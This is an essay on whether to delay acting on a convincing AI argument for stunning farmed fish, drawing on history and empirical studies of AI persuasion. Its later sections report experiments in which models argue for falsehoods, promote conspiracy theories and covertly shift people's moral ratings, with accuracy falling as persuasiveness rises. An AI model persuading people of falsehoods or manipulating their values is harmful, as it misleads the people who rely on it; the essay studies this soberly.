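Nebel has a thought experiment that helps to tell whether someone's real reason for keeping a practice is the difficulty and expense of changing it. A genie offers the British Parliament a free switch to driving on the right. Traffic signs reverse overnight, and drivers wake up with vivid memories of having always driven on that side. Many people would say that Parliament then has no reason to prefer the left just because it is the existing side. We can imagine a similar offer to a government about fish farms, in which every farm has a working machine, trained staff and trained inspectors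 by morning. Someone who would accept at once was worried about the difficulty and expense of the change. Someone who would still refuse has another reason and should say what it is.

In a 1955 referendum, about 83% of Swedish voters wanted to keep driving on the left. Parliament decided in 1963 to change anyway, and drivers moved to the right on 3 September 1967. Swedes bought more cars and built more roads in the eight years before the decision, which made the change more expensive. The delay after the decision was useful because people knew the change was coming, and officials used those four years to rebuild junctions, prepare signs and teach drivers what to do.

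Delaying the law also removes some of the costs of stunning and mostly postpones others. A farmer of 61 who had meant to stop at 65 loses almost nothing if the law takes effect in four years. A farmer of 35 will have to buy the machine either way. If it costs 50 units and money earns 5% a year, paying in four years instead of now saves about 9 units. The other 41 remain, and the country goes without whatever good the machines would have done in the meantime.

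Waiting can reduce the cost of replacing existing equipment, but only if the law settles in the meantime what farms must buy next. Suppose the line of conveyors and tanks on which a farm kills its fish costs 40 units and lasts ten years. If the government orders every farm to replace its line now, a farm whose line is six years old loses 16 units of remaining use. After four more years that line has worn out, and replacing it wastes nothing. But if nothing is decided by then, the farm will buy another line of the old kind, and an order soon afterwards would waste nearly all of the new 40 units.

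A government can avoid this waste by requiring stunning on every new line from today and giving the other farms four years to comply. If lines wear out at a steady rate, this also cuts by a fifth the number of fish killed without stunning during those four years.

Training inspectors takes time too, and enforcement matters because a rule that farms follow badly can backfire. But if a country debates for three years before it hires any trainees, the training will still take just as long afterwards. It could train them during the debate, at the risk of wasting their wages if the argument about the fish turns out to be wrong.

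If stunning raises prices and a fifth of sales move to imported fish killed without stunning, the law achieves at most about four-fifths of what it otherwise would. Waiting six years won't change that unless the government uses the time to negotiate rules for imports.

Some costs of the reform are permanent, such as the electricity for the machine and slightly higher prices in the shops. Waiting doesn't reduce these costs, so they aren't a reason to postpone the reform, though the country should reject it if they outweigh the good it does. People sometimes include them in the case for waiting because they make the total look bigger.

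So transition costs are mostly a reason to allow time between deciding on a reform and putting it into effect. They are a much weaker reason to delay the decision, because farmers don't know whether to prepare until it is made.

### Understanding before acting

A different worry is that people might do the right thing without knowing why. The philosopher Alison Hills describes a woman who has always enjoyed eating meat. When a reliable friend tells her that it is wrong, she believes it without further thought. Hills argues that even if the friend is right, the woman still doesn't understand why eating meat is wrong. Understanding includes being able to explain the reasons in her own words and to reach the right conclusion in a similar case. Hills thinks that we need this understanding to act well, which includes acting for the right reasons, and to justify ourselves to others.

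An AI model could easily take the friend's place. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, considers a doctor who accepts a system's diagnosis and drops their own reasoning. If the system gives no reasons, the doctor has nothing to put in its place and becomes dependent without understanding. Lange recommends treating the system's output as one reason among others instead of as a replacement for them. From such concerns people can build a case for waiting:

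1. It is important that people do right because they see why it is right.
2. People who reform a practice because an AI model argued for it may not see why.
3. Seeing why takes time.
4. So society should wait until people understand the argument before it acts on it.

The second step is weaker when the AI gives an argument than when it gives only a verdict. The fish argument has only three reasons, and the reader sees them along with the conclusion. Anyone who can follow them, restate them and say what they imply about crabs already has much of what Hills asks for.

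The larger problem is that the first three steps don't support the fourth. They show that understanding is valuable and takes time, but people can think about why it might be wrong to kill conscious fish without continuing to do it. A shopper who suspects that the argument is right can stop buying fish killed this way tonight and spend the next year working out the reasons. Understanding also mainly benefits the person who has it, or who will have to explain their conduct, while the fish suffer. It would be strange to tell a victim that we are going to continue for now so that we can stop for the right reasons. Hills's account concerns what people lack when they defer, and one can accept all of it while thinking that a person who has only the friend's word should stop hurting others in the meantime.

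Still, some people's understanding affects how well a reform works. A worker who knows what stunning is for will notice a fish whose gills still move regularly and stun it again, while a worker who knows only that the machine must be used may take its green light as enough. The first worker has the ability to handle new cases that Hills describes, which a farm can teach in a few days of training.

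Legislators need to understand the argument too. A farmer who must spend a lot of money or close down can fairly ask for a justification, and the committee's failure to refute the AI isn't one. A minister should be able to explain each step of the argument and answer the usual objections without help. That is a good reason to delay a vote for some months, or perhaps a year if the public debate is only beginning.

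Wanting people to understand the argument is not a reason to wait until everyone does. If a fifth of the people who don't yet understand it come to understand it each year, about half of the original group still won't understand it after three years, and about a tenth won't after ten. Few citizens could give a good philosophical account of why cruelty to dogs is wrong, but most countries have laws against it, and no one suggests repealing those laws until citizens can explain them.

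### When each reason runs out

A reason for a limited wait has to include an event that will end it. Under Chesterton's rule, the wait ends when the reformer knows what the fence is for. If the reason is that preparation reduces the costs of the change, the wait ends when the preparation is done. If ministers, inspectors and workers need to understand what they are doing, it ends when they do. These waits can overlap. If it takes eighteen months to find out how stunning affects the meat, two years to train inspectors and a year to hold a proper debate, a government that starts all three together needs two years, not four and a half.

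Other reasons have no end date. If the Czech carp ponds are worth keeping as the particular things they are, they will be just as worth keeping in fifty years. The hidden usefulness of an old custom is also a lasting reason to leave it alone, where the people it harms have been able to change it. But neither kind of reason applies to killing fish without stunning. Anyone who thinks they do should oppose the reform outright, because a review period that ends in reform would destroy what they want to protect.

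The remaining reasons justify neither kind of wait. The age of a practice is not a good reason to keep it when its victims never had a say in it. Waiting until everybody understands the argument means waiting for people who may never look at it. A farm's preference to pay for its machine in four years rather than now does not justify a delay either, because people would rather put off almost any bill.

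## What does waiting cost, and who bears it?

If the argument under review is right, even a review that lasts no longer than necessary allows harm to continue. A country that takes two years to train inspectors and study the meat keeps killing fish while they are conscious for those two years. People who think their society has few serious faults will tend to give this harm little weight. Williams (2015) argues in *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe* that they are too confident, because we are probably taking part in some great wrong without knowing it.

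### How likely is a wrong that nobody has noticed?

Williams, a philosopher, counts wrongdoing as a moral catastrophe if it is serious, happens on a large scale and is the responsibility of many members of society. American slavery qualifies, because many people who owned no slaves still bought what enslaved people produced. Williams's first argument that something comparable is going on now draws on history:

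1. Nearly every past society committed serious wrongs, and many of the people involved sincerely believed they were acting well.
2. We are in much the same position. The Romans were proud to have abolished human sacrifice while they owned slaves and crucified people.
3. So we probably have serious blind spots too.

One objection to the second step is that modern democracies find their mistakes sooner than Rome did, because they have universities, a free press and campaigners who speak for the powerless. Williams accepts that some generation may eventually get everything right. But he thinks that generation's parents would probably have got nearly everything right, and his own parents grew up when Americans took racial segregation for granted. He also says he is not a historian and that the first step is largely his impression.

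His second argument doesn't rely on history. Suppose we are 95% sure that each of fifteen practices, such as imprisoning so many people or doing so little about world poverty, is not a moral catastrophe. If the fifteen judgments are independent, the chance that all of them are right is 0.95^15, or about 46%, so it is more likely than not that at least one is wrong.

The result depends heavily on how the judgments are related. The chance of at least one catastrophe is

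- 5% if the fifteen judgments are right or wrong together
- 54% if they are independent
- 75% if at most one of them can be wrong

Williams thinks 54% is too low, because his list is short and because many possible mistakes exclude each other. For example, we can't be punishing the same criminals both too harshly and too leniently. But other possible mistakes depend on the same fact. If fish feel nothing, neither slaughter without stunning nor crowded tanks can wrong them by making them suffer.

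Neither argument shows what the catastrophe is, so neither shows that the AI's argument about fish is right. Society can also go wrong in opposite directions, by fighting too many foreign wars or by failing to rescue people from tyrants. A reform can itself be the catastrophe, as compulsory sterilisation was.

For this reason Williams wants societies to find their mistakes sooner and be able to correct them quickly, rather than act on every suspicion. He recommends saving money for the costs of moral change, avoiding building towns that work only for people with cars, and writing expiry dates into laws, so that a policy lapses unless people who have lived under it choose to keep it. In the fish case, parliament could require stunning now under a law that lapses in three years unless members vote to renew it after reading the review.

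A society that can change quickly can also adopt bad reforms quickly, and Williams admits that extreme measures taken for the sake of progress may need undoing. He criticises the American constitutional amendment that established Prohibition because it made a mistaken policy hard to reverse. But the amendment that abolished slavery is just as hard to reverse, and few people would want to make it easier to repeal.

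In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) takes Williams's worry much further, arguing that AI systems that reflect carefully on ethics should eventually make most important decisions, partly because people would ignore moral advice they disliked. That is a guess, but if it is right, some reviews would drag on because nobody cared about the findings. Even this proposal includes a waiting period, since the systems would first have to show good motives, skill in philosophy and sound judgment in less important decisions.

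### What the word "gradually" cost

The abolition of the British slave trade shows how much harm a delay can do and how hard that harm is to measure. On 2 April 1792 William Wilberforce asked the House of Commons to abolish the trade. Henry Dundas, the home secretary, proposed ending it "gradually". The Commons accepted his amendment by 193 votes to 125, then passed the amended motion by 230 to 85.

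Three weeks later Dundas suggested ending the trade on 1 January 1800. The Commons preferred 1 January 1796, and Dundas withdrew from the proceedings. The House of Lords asked for more evidence, heard witnesses on six days and put the matter off to its next session, where it stalled. Parliament did not abolish the trade until 1807.

Mullen (2021), in *Henry Dundas*, reports that from 1793 British ships made more than two thousand further slaving voyages, carrying over 583,000 Africans. That is about 40,000 people a year. How many of them we should attribute to the delay depends on what would otherwise have happened. If we spread the voyages evenly over the period, the answer is

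- 583,000 if the trade would have ended at the start of 1793
- about 460,000 if the Commons' date of 1796 would have become law
- about 300,000 if Dundas's date of 1800 would have become law
- none if Parliament could not have ended the trade before 1807

McCarthy (2022) defends something close to the last answer in *Bad History*. The Lords and King George III opposed abolition. Enslaved people in the French colony of Saint-Domingue, now Haiti, had revolted in 1791, and Britain was at war with France from 1793. These events led many MPs to think reform would invite revolution. McCarthy cites the historian David Richardson, who judges that abolition as a government policy was "inconceivable before 1806–7".

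Mullen accepts that immediate abolition had little chance in April 1792. Stephen Fuller, Jamaica's agent in London, believed his side would have won in the Commons without Dundas's amendment, and Wilberforce thought no bill could get through the Lords. Mullen's case against Dundas rests more on his later conduct. In 1794 Dundas told Wilberforce he had used all his influence to keep the question from coming up, at least during the war. In March 1796 he spoke against an abolition bill, and the Commons rejected it by 74 votes to 70. Wilberforce complained that ten or twelve of his supporters were in the country or at the opera.

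McCarthy answers that Dundas can hardly have controlled the Scottish MPs, because 31 of them did not vote. She is probably right that the Lords would have blocked the bill anyway, but even a small chance that they would have given way matters when so many people were at risk. British ships carried some 400,000 Africans across the Atlantic after that vote. If there was one chance in ten that the Lords would have given way, then winning the vote would have spared about 40,000 people in expectation.

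The dispute is mainly about how much to blame one man. When we assess the harm of Britain's delay, the Lords' resistance is part of the delay and doesn't excuse it. If both houses had been willing to act in 1792, most of the 583,000 would not have crossed in British ships. Some might have crossed in foreign ones, as opponents of abolition predicted. Even if foreign traders had carried a third of them, about 390,000 people lost their freedom or their lives because of the delay.

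Dundas wanted to give merchants and planters time to arrange their affairs without loss, and to let planters import enough Africans to sustain the enslaved population. He also insisted on the cooperation of the colonial assemblies, which planters controlled. In 1797 the government asked those assemblies to improve the treatment of enslaved people. By 1804 only Barbados had attempted a law, and Mullen calls that attempt token.

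The harm continued after the trade ended. Africans who survived the voyage were enslaved for life or until emancipation in the 1830s, and so were their children.

### Desegregation "with all deliberate speed"

In 1954 the US Supreme Court ruled that racial segregation in public schools was unconstitutional. A year later, it told the lower courts to see that school districts admitted Black children "with all deliberate speed". Districts had real work to do, such as redrawing school boundaries and rearranging buses. The Court required school boards to show that they needed any extra time, but it set no deadline.

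In the 1964–65 school year, a decade after the Supreme Court ruled against school segregation, 2.3% of Black pupils in the eleven states of the former Confederacy went to school with any white pupils, according to figures collected by the political scientist Gerald Rosenberg. At that pace, desegregation would have taken more than four centuries. The South had between two and three million Black pupils throughout that decade, so together they spent roughly 25 million school years in segregated schools after the ruling.

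Desegregation then sped up. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 let the federal government withhold money from segregated schools, and in 1969 the Supreme Court ordered districts to desegregate at once. By 1970–71, about 86% of Black pupils in the same states attended school with white pupils. Most districts could evidently have moved much faster than they had.

We can't blame all of this on the Court's choice of words. In the border states, such as Maryland and Kentucky, more than half of Black pupils were in mixed schools by 1964 under the same ruling. Further south, politicians organised resistance, and they might have defied a strict deadline too. Prince Edward County in Virginia closed its public schools in 1959 to avoid integrating them, and most of its Black children had no formal schooling for four years. As with the slave trade, we can estimate the harm from the whole delay much more easily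 than the share of it that one decision caused.

In April 1963 eight white clergymen in Birmingham, Alabama, called the civil rights demonstrations there "unwise and untimely" and urged people to rely on negotiation and the courts. Martin Luther King Jr., then in jail for marching, answered them in his "Letter from Birmingham Jail". Black Americans had heard the word "Wait" for years, he wrote, and it "has almost always meant 'Never.'" He said he had yet to join a protest that seemed well timed to people who had not suffered from segregation. His own side had twice postponed its demonstrations because of the city's mayoral election, so he was not against every delay. He objected to the idea that time cures wrongs by itself, since people can use time well or badly.

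King was answering people who said they shared his aim and weren't asking for more years to find out whether segregation was wrong. People who want a review of the fish argument do have an open question, so his letter doesn't show that they should drop it. It does give them reason to ask whether anyone is working on the question.

### How many fish, and how much pain?

Mood, Lara and colleagues (2023) estimate in *Estimating global numbers of farmed fishes killed for food annually* that 124 billion farmed fish were killed for food in 2019, with a range of 78 to 171 billion. They divided the tonnage that countries report for each species by a typical weight at slaughter. The weights are the main source of uncertainty, especially for small fish such as the pond loach, which alone accounts for between 14 and 36 billion. For 2022, Fishcount's *Numbers of farmed fish slaughtered each year* gives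 130 billion.

Nobody counts how many of these fish die without stunning. Mood and colleagues, who work for animal welfare organisations, say it is the overwhelming majority, and the 2026 review *Stunning methods in aquaculture slaughter and their implications for fish welfare* reports the same. Mood and colleagues also estimate that less than 1% of farmed fish have any fish-specific legal protection at slaughter.

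Carpenter, Vanderzwalmen and Lambert (2025), in *Economic Feasibility of Implementing Stunning for Farmed Fish in the EU*, report that farms in the European Union produce 286 million seabream, 213 million seabass, 66 million trout and 45 million carp a year, and routinely kill them without stunning. That is 610 million fish a year, or about 1.7 million a day. The two million salmon that EU farms produce each year are typically stunned.

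We can use these numbers to estimate what a year's wait would cost if the country in the fish example were the size of the EU. The expected amount of suffering that stunning would prevent in a year is

- number of fish × minutes each stays conscious × chance that fish suffer × share that the machines stun properly

Suppose the fish stay conscious for five minutes on average, though this varies a lot. Carpenter and colleagues mention reports of seabass taking up to 20 minutes to lose consciousness in water full of carbon dioxide. Suppose also that the machines stun 80% of the fish, since electrical stunning isn't fully reliable.

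The chance that fish suffer is the hardest number to estimate. *Humane stunning or stun/killing in the slaughter of wild-caught finfish* describes a scientific consensus that fish are sentient. A minority of researchers disagree, among them the neuroscientist Brian Key, who argues that fish lack the brain structures that pain requires. If we put the chance at 50%, a year's delay means about 1.2 billion expected minutes of suffering, or about 2,300 years. At 10%, it means about 460 years. The expected suffering falls in proportion to the chance that fish feel pain, so it is negligible only if we are nearly certain that they don't.

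These minutes don't measure intensity. A minute of suffocation may be terrible for a fish or only mildly unpleasant, and a review could usefully examine which it is.

Waiting also saves money. Carpenter and colleagues, one of whom works for the campaign group Eurogroup for Animals, estimate that stunning typically adds about six cents per kilogram to the cost of fish. The fish in their study weigh a little over 600 grams on average, so that is about four cents per fish, or roughly €23 million a year for all 610 million. On the assumptions above, preventing one expected minute of suffering costs about two cents if the chance that fish suffer is 50%, and about ten cents if it is 10%.

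Some farms would bear much more of this than others. Of the 17 types of farm that Carpenter and colleagues examined, 16 would stay profitable, and some trout farms would even save money on labour. The exception, large carp ponds in Poland, was already losing money. Carp farms face the highest costs because they are small. Carpenter and colleagues may have overestimated the burden, though, because they assumed that each farm buys its own machine instead of sharing one.

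The EU has been waiting since 2020, when the European Commission announced that it would revise its animal welfare laws. In January 2023, the Commission suggested specific rules for killing the main farmed species. When Carpenter and colleagues published their study in September 2025, EU law still did not require farms to stun fish. At 610 million a year, farms killed about three billion fish without stunning in those five years. Not all of these killings without stunning could have been avoided, because drafting a law and training inspectors would have taken some of that time.

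### Why people undercount these costs

Governments don't collect the figures they would need to work out how many animals another year of review would affect. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization publishes figures for slaughtered birds and mammals by both weight and number, but it reports farmed fish only in tonnes.

The victims also have little or no say in how long reform is delayed. Enslaved Africans had no vote in Parliament. Britons sent more than 500 petitions against the slave trade in 1792, but 63 members of the Commons had West Indian connections in 1796. Planters and merchants spent over £2,000 defending the trade in 1792 and 1793, twice what abolitionists spent attacking it. Southern states kept most Black adults from voting while their school boards asked for more time to desegregate. Fish depend entirely on people who choose to speak for them.

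People who would lose from a reform can usually say how much they would lose. In Parliament, the planters' allies spoke of widows and orphans whose last savings were in West Indian property, and Dundas's plan offered to compensate merchants for their losses. When Parliament abolished slavery itself in 1833, it set aside £20 million for the slave owners and nothing for the people they had enslaved. In the fish case, a local newspaper can name a carp farm that closes and photograph its owner, but nobody can point to the particular fish that would have died unconscious if the law had come a year earlier.

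Long delays also tend to build up from short ones. Wilberforce brought his motions one at a time, and each defeat seemed to postpone abolition by only a year or so. No MP ever voted on whether British ships should carry another 583,000 Africans. Similarly, a six-year fish review might begin as a two-year review that ministers extend by a year four times. They would find the harm harder to overlook if each request for another year had to state the number of fish that farms would kill without stunning in that year.

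Similar errors can hide the costs of acting. Carrie Buck, whom Virginia sterilised, had little more say in her sterilisation than the victims of delay have in the delay. Advocates of reform can also overcount the harm of waiting. In 2021 Edinburgh's council approved a plaque that attributes the enslavement of more than half a million Africans to Dundas's actions, as if the Lords and the king would otherwise have given way. Someone who blames a review for 610 million fish a year dying conscious makes a similar mistake unless they subtract the fish that would have died that way even under the law, because a machine failed or a farm ignored the rule.

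## How much should a convincing AI argument change our minds?

How bad it is to delay for a year depends on how likely the argument for stunning is to be right. People who have read it found it convincing and couldn't say what was wrong with it, which seems relevant. Some will feel that this nearly settles the matter, while others give it almost no weight because they have felt just as sure of things that turned out to be false.

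### Convinced by every side in turn

The psychiatrist Scott Alexander defended the second attitude in his 2013 essay *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*. As a young man he read Immanuel Velikovsky's *Ages in Chaos*, a work of pseudohistory about the ancient world, and found it so obviously correct that he could hardly be bothered to look for replies. When he did read the replies, they seemed so obviously correct that he felt stupid for having believed the book. The replies to the replies then convinced him too, and this went on for several rounds.

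Alexander stopped being swayed by eccentric historians after reading more of them. One explained Noah's flood as a memory of the fall of Atlantis, another as a memory of a change in the Earth's orbit, and another as a memory of a wave from a meteor strike. Each theory seemed practically proven, but they couldn't all be true. He decided that he was gullible about ancient history and should accept what the professors believe, ignoring clever arguments to the contrary even when he can't answer them.

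Epistemic learned helplessness is the policy of not acting on arguments one cannot refute, because one knows one can be persuaded of false things. Alexander keeps it for notoriously deceptive arguments in fields he knows little about, and trusts his own reasoning elsewhere. But he thinks most people should use it much more widely, since a smooth enough talker could otherwise argue them into anything. He gives the example of responsible doctors, who ignore exciting new studies until other people have repeated and pooled them, because so many medical studies are wrong.

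He also admits that although people who lack the habit are more likely to become terrorists or followers of Velikovsky, they are the only ones who can notice that something basic is wrong and get everyone else to consider it. If everyone had the habit, society would never correct the wrongs it started with.

A law student commenting on Alexander's repost cited Buck v. Bell, in which the Supreme Court upheld compulsory sterilisation. The student found the arguments for sterilisation very convincing, and noted that the only dissenter, Pierce Butler, gave no reasons. Someone who opposed sterilisation in 1927 without being able to answer those arguments would have been right, but a member of Parliament who rejected Wilberforce's case against the slave trade in the same way would have been wrong. Rejecting arguments one can't answer protects whatever a person already believes, which is why it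 looks so much like status quo bias. Alexander himself remarks that in some circles it sounds weird to say that astrology doesn't work.

We can adopt the policy in part, because it rests on the claim that false arguments convince us about as often as true ones, and that claim can be more or less accurate.

### Putting a number on it

The likelihood ratio measures how much more probable it is that we would meet so convincing an argument if its conclusion were true than if it were false. To use it, we express our belief as odds and multiply:

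- odds after reading the argument = odds before × likelihood ratio

Suppose we think there is a 5% chance that some accepted practice is a serious wrong, which is odds of 1 to 19, and an AI then gives a convincing argument that it is. If true conclusions are ten times as likely as false ones to come with an argument that convincing, the odds become 10 to 19, or about 34%. If they are only one and a half times as likely, the odds become 1.5 to 19, or about 7%. If the AI could have argued either side equally well, we should stay at 5%. Alexander likewise argues that convincingness isn't evidence if false arguments sound just as convincing as true ones.

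The starting probability matters as much as the ratio. The claim about fish isn't startling enough to justify starting at 5%, since most researchers in the field think fish are sentient, and almost everyone thinks it wrong to cause severe suffering for little reason. A person who starts at 50% ends up at 60% with the low ratio and 91% with the high one. So someone who says the AI's argument shouldn't move them still has to say how likely they thought the claim was before they read it, and the fact that farms have always done it this way is a poor reason to start at 5%.

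If experts fail to refute the argument, that is separate evidence with its own ratio. Suppose a panel of ethicists and physiologists would find the mistake in 80% of bad arguments and wrongly reject 10% of good ones. The panel would then fail to reject 20% of bad arguments and 90% of good ones, a ratio of 4.5. Multiplied by the reader's own ratio of 1.5, that raises a 5% belief to about 26%. We may multiply the two only if the experts did something the reader didn't, such as looking up the studies. If they just read the text and found it persuasive, they mostly repeated what the reader had already done.

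### How often does the false side win?

Until recently, anyone doing this calculation had to guess the ratio. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, came close to measuring it. In the last of their four experiments, people answered 30 questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, all with correct answers. An adviser, either OpenAI's GPT-5 or another participant, then tried to talk them out of an answer they had been very confident about. The researchers randomly assigned the adviser to argue for the truth or for a falsehood.

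GPT-5 succeeded 78% of the time when it was arguing for the truth and 63% of the time when it wasn't, a ratio of about 1.2. The human advisers succeeded 65% and 33% of the time, a ratio of about 2. The difference between the two gaps could easily be due to chance, so these results don't establish that people are better at detecting false arguments from other people than from an AI.

The first experiment used the older GPT-4.5 and questions that people had been unsure about. The model won more often with false answers (82%) than with true ones (76%), though this gap could also be due to chance.

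Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were undecided about. An AI then argued for or against it. In the first of four experiments, which used a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards, belief rose by 13.6 points out of 100 when the AI argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against it. A fact-check rated 91% of the theories false, so on average the AI was about as persuasive when arguing for false views as for true ones. However, large shifts towards the truth were more common. When the AI argued against the theory, 16% of people moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% when it argued in favour.

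These figures give the following ratios, with what each would do to a belief of 5% and to one of 50%.

| What happened | AI or person argued for the truth | Argued for a falsehood | Ratio | 5% becomes | 50% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 won, people unsure at first (Jones and colleagues) | 76% | 82% | 0.9 | 5% | 48% |
| GPT-5 won, people confident at first (Jones and colleagues) | 78% | 63% | 1.2 | 6% | 55% |
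| Human adviser won, people confident at first (Jones and colleagues) | 65% | 33% | 2.0 | 9% | 66% |
| AI moved someone by 40 points or more (Costello and colleagues) | 16% | 7% | 2.3 | 11% | 70% |

The last row treats every conspiracy theory as false, which is nearly right. All four ratios are far below 10. A reader who feels that the fish argument has more or less proved its conclusion is probably treating the ratio as 10 or more.

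Impressions of argument quality were no more reliable. In Costello and colleagues' first experiment, people rated the AI's arguments 4.11 on average, on a scale from 1 to 5, when it promoted the conspiracy theory and 3.84 when it argued against it. They had picked theories they half believed, so the misleading AI had the easier task of agreeing with them.

These experiments probably understate the ratio for an ordinary AI argument, because the researchers gave the models a side to argue and usually allowed them to lie. When Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to use only accurate claims, the effect of its arguments for conspiracy theories fell from 11.9 points to 4.6, while the effect of its arguments against them hardly changed. GPT-5.2 mostly refused to promote the theories even without that instruction, and often argued against them instead. So it matters a lot what the model was asked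 to do. A good case for stunning fish is weak evidence if a campaign group told the model to write the best case it could. If a civil servant instead asked which way of killing fish is right, and the model chose stunning, that choice is some evidence too.

The other, less comforting difference is that nobody tells us the correct answer to a moral question after we discuss it with an AI. In Jones and colleagues' experiments, people learned to distrust an adviser that was always wrong, but only if the researchers told them the correct answer after each conversation. Without that feedback, a consistently wrong model still persuaded them 48% of the time, and a consistently right one 38%. We therefore have little chance to learn which AI systems deserve our trust on moral questions.

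### Being moved without being moved by the reasons

If people change their minds because of an AI's reasons, convincing many readers would be a fairly good sign for the argument. Landes and colleagues tested in Britain whether people do, using everyday dilemmas. In one, someone has promised to sell an uncle an old laptop for $200, then finds it would fetch $300 online. GPT-4o wrote short passages of advice for the generous choice and for the selfish one, and participants rated what the person should do on a 100-point scale.

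In the first study, 189 people read advice attributed to either ChatGPT or a philosopher called Frederick Shields. Selfish advice led to answers about 13 points more selfish than generous advice did. The adviser's name made no significant difference to the answers, although people rated the philosopher as more reliable.

In the second study, 490 people first asked an AI about their own problems, and it answered either sensibly or absurdly. Its absurd advice to someone with lazy teammates included daily interpretive dance and at least three varieties of potted plant. The same AI then advised people on a dilemma such as the laptop one, and its earlier absurd advice did not significantly reduce its influence.

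The third study had 663 participants, and all the advice was selfish. One group read the advice with good reasons, and another read only a recommendation and a neutral summary of the problem. The good reasons persuaded people no more than the bare recommendation. Another group read absurd reasons, such as that laptops become sentient and might feel underappreciated at $200. These moved answers about 7 points in the generous direction, roughly as far as the bare recommendation moved them in the selfish direction. Landes and colleagues did not predict this reversal and advise caution about it. They think people defer to an AI's moral advice as long as nothing in it looks obviously wrong.

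The laptop dilemma may be too easy to show how much reasons can affect people's judgments, since everyone can already see that $300 is more than $200. Reasons might matter more in the case of fish, because few people know what an electric current does to a carp. Still, if a government found that most citizens agreed with the AI's argument about fish, it would mainly have learned that they saw nothing absurd in it.

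The influence can also last. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 people in Hong Kong to rate on a nine-point scale how immoral certain acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. Each person then discussed four of the acts with a chatbot secretly instructed to change their rating, and four with a chatbot that avoided the subject of morality. When the first chatbot argued for leniency, the average rating fell from 7.5 to 7.0, and was 6.8 two weeks later. When it argued for strictness, the average rose from 3.2 to 4.4, and was 4.7 two weeks later. The other ratings hardly changed. People found the two chatbots about equally convincing, which suggests they didn't notice the pressure.

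The study is small, and only 47 people came back after two weeks. The chatbot always pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale, but people who give an extreme rating tend to give a milder one the next time anyway. The comparison ratings averaged 5.4, too close to the middle for such a drift to show. Teng and colleagues report extra analyses that rule out this drift as the explanation, but the study would have been a better test if the chatbot had pushed some high ratings even higher.

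We also can't tell whether the new ratings were better or worse than the old ones. Hohnen-Ford, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can Generative AI help people navigate Radical Moral Disagreements?* that someone whose rating changes after talking to an AI may have reconsidered, or may only have grown tired or deferred to a voice that sounded authoritative.

A larger pair of experiments found similar persistence without the midpoint problem. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) set up one version of GPT-4o to reason from moral rules and another from consequences. In the first experiment, 124 people discussed 20 moral dilemmas with one of the versions. Each version strengthened its own way of thinking in the people who used it and left the other roughly unchanged. Two weeks later, both effects remained, though the rule-based version's had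 faded a little. Again, we can't say that either group had come closer to the truth.

### More facts, and more of them wrong

In the largest study of AI persuasion, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults each talk to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Of the eight strategies they tried, the most effective was to fill the conversation with facts and evidence, which moved opinions by 10.6 points out of 100, compared with 8.3 when the model was simply told to be persuasive. Appealing to the listener's moral values worked less well than the simple instruction. Tailoring arguments to the individual, which many people fear most, added less than half a point.

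People respond to evidence, but the evidence became less accurate as the amount of it increased. With ordinary instructions, 78% of the claims made by one version of GPT-4o were accurate. When the researchers told it to concentrate on information, the figure fell to 62%. They estimate that an AI set up to be as persuasive as possible would make about 22 checkable claims in a conversation and get 30% of them wrong. The average AI in the study made between five and six and got 16% wrong. That is roughly seven false claims instead of one, and the conversation would be too short for the person to check any of them.

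The models' persuasiveness doesn't seem to have come from their false claims. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to invent evidence, it became less accurate but no more persuasive. The errors seem to be a by-product of making so many claims. Newer models weren't always more accurate. GPT-4.5 got more of its claims wrong than GPT-3.5, which was over two years older.

This counts in favour of the short version of the fish argument. A reader can hold its three steps in mind and question each one. If an AI wrote a forty-page version with two hundred references, readers would probably find it more convincing but have less reason to be convinced.

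### Would a professor's argument have to wait?

Suppose a professor at the national university had written the argument about fish, word for word. Someone who would accept a one-year review of the professor's version but wants six years for the AI's needs a reason for the extra five years. If they can't give one, their distrust of the source is itself a bias, and it favors the existing practice.

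Who wrote an argument hardly matters to a reader who can check every step, but for everyone else it is evidence. One difference between AI and human authors is training. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a model to predict which replies would change people's opinions most, then had chatbots use it to choose the best of at least twelve candidates at every turn. Professors also learn what audiences respond to, but not from tens of thousands of scored conversations. For open models, which anyone can adapt, this method made conversations 2.3 points more persuasive and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. The choices companies make in ordinary training can matter more. Two versions of GPT-4o, released months apart, differed by 3.5 points in persuasiveness, and the more persuasive version's share of accurate claims was about 12 points lower.

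Another difference is the number of attempts. Say a single draft of an argument has a 20% chance of being unanswerable if its conclusion is true and a 2% chance if it is false. An unanswerable draft is then ten times as likely if the conclusion is true, which raises a 5% belief to 34%. But an advocate can have an AI write a hundred drafts and publish the best, and the reader would see the same text. The chance that at least one of the hundred is unanswerable is about 87% for a false conclusion and nearly 100% for a true one. The ratio drops from 10 to about 1.15, and the 5% belief rises to less than 6%.

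If three people who have never met find an argument sound, their agreement is stronger evidence than agreement among three copies of one AI model, because the copies will tend to miss the same flaws.

A lobbyist with a large staff could produce the same effects without AI, and a professor whose salary comes from a maker of stunning machines also deserves some suspicion. A civil servant who asks a model one neutral question and publishes the first answer mostly avoids the selection problem. So it makes sense to discount a text for how it was produced, not for its AI label. The experiments suggest that most people don't discount for either. Landes and colleagues found that the label had no effect on persuasion. In Jones and colleagues' last experiment, 94% of the people who talked to GPT-5 realised it was an AI, and it still won them over more often than the human advisers did.

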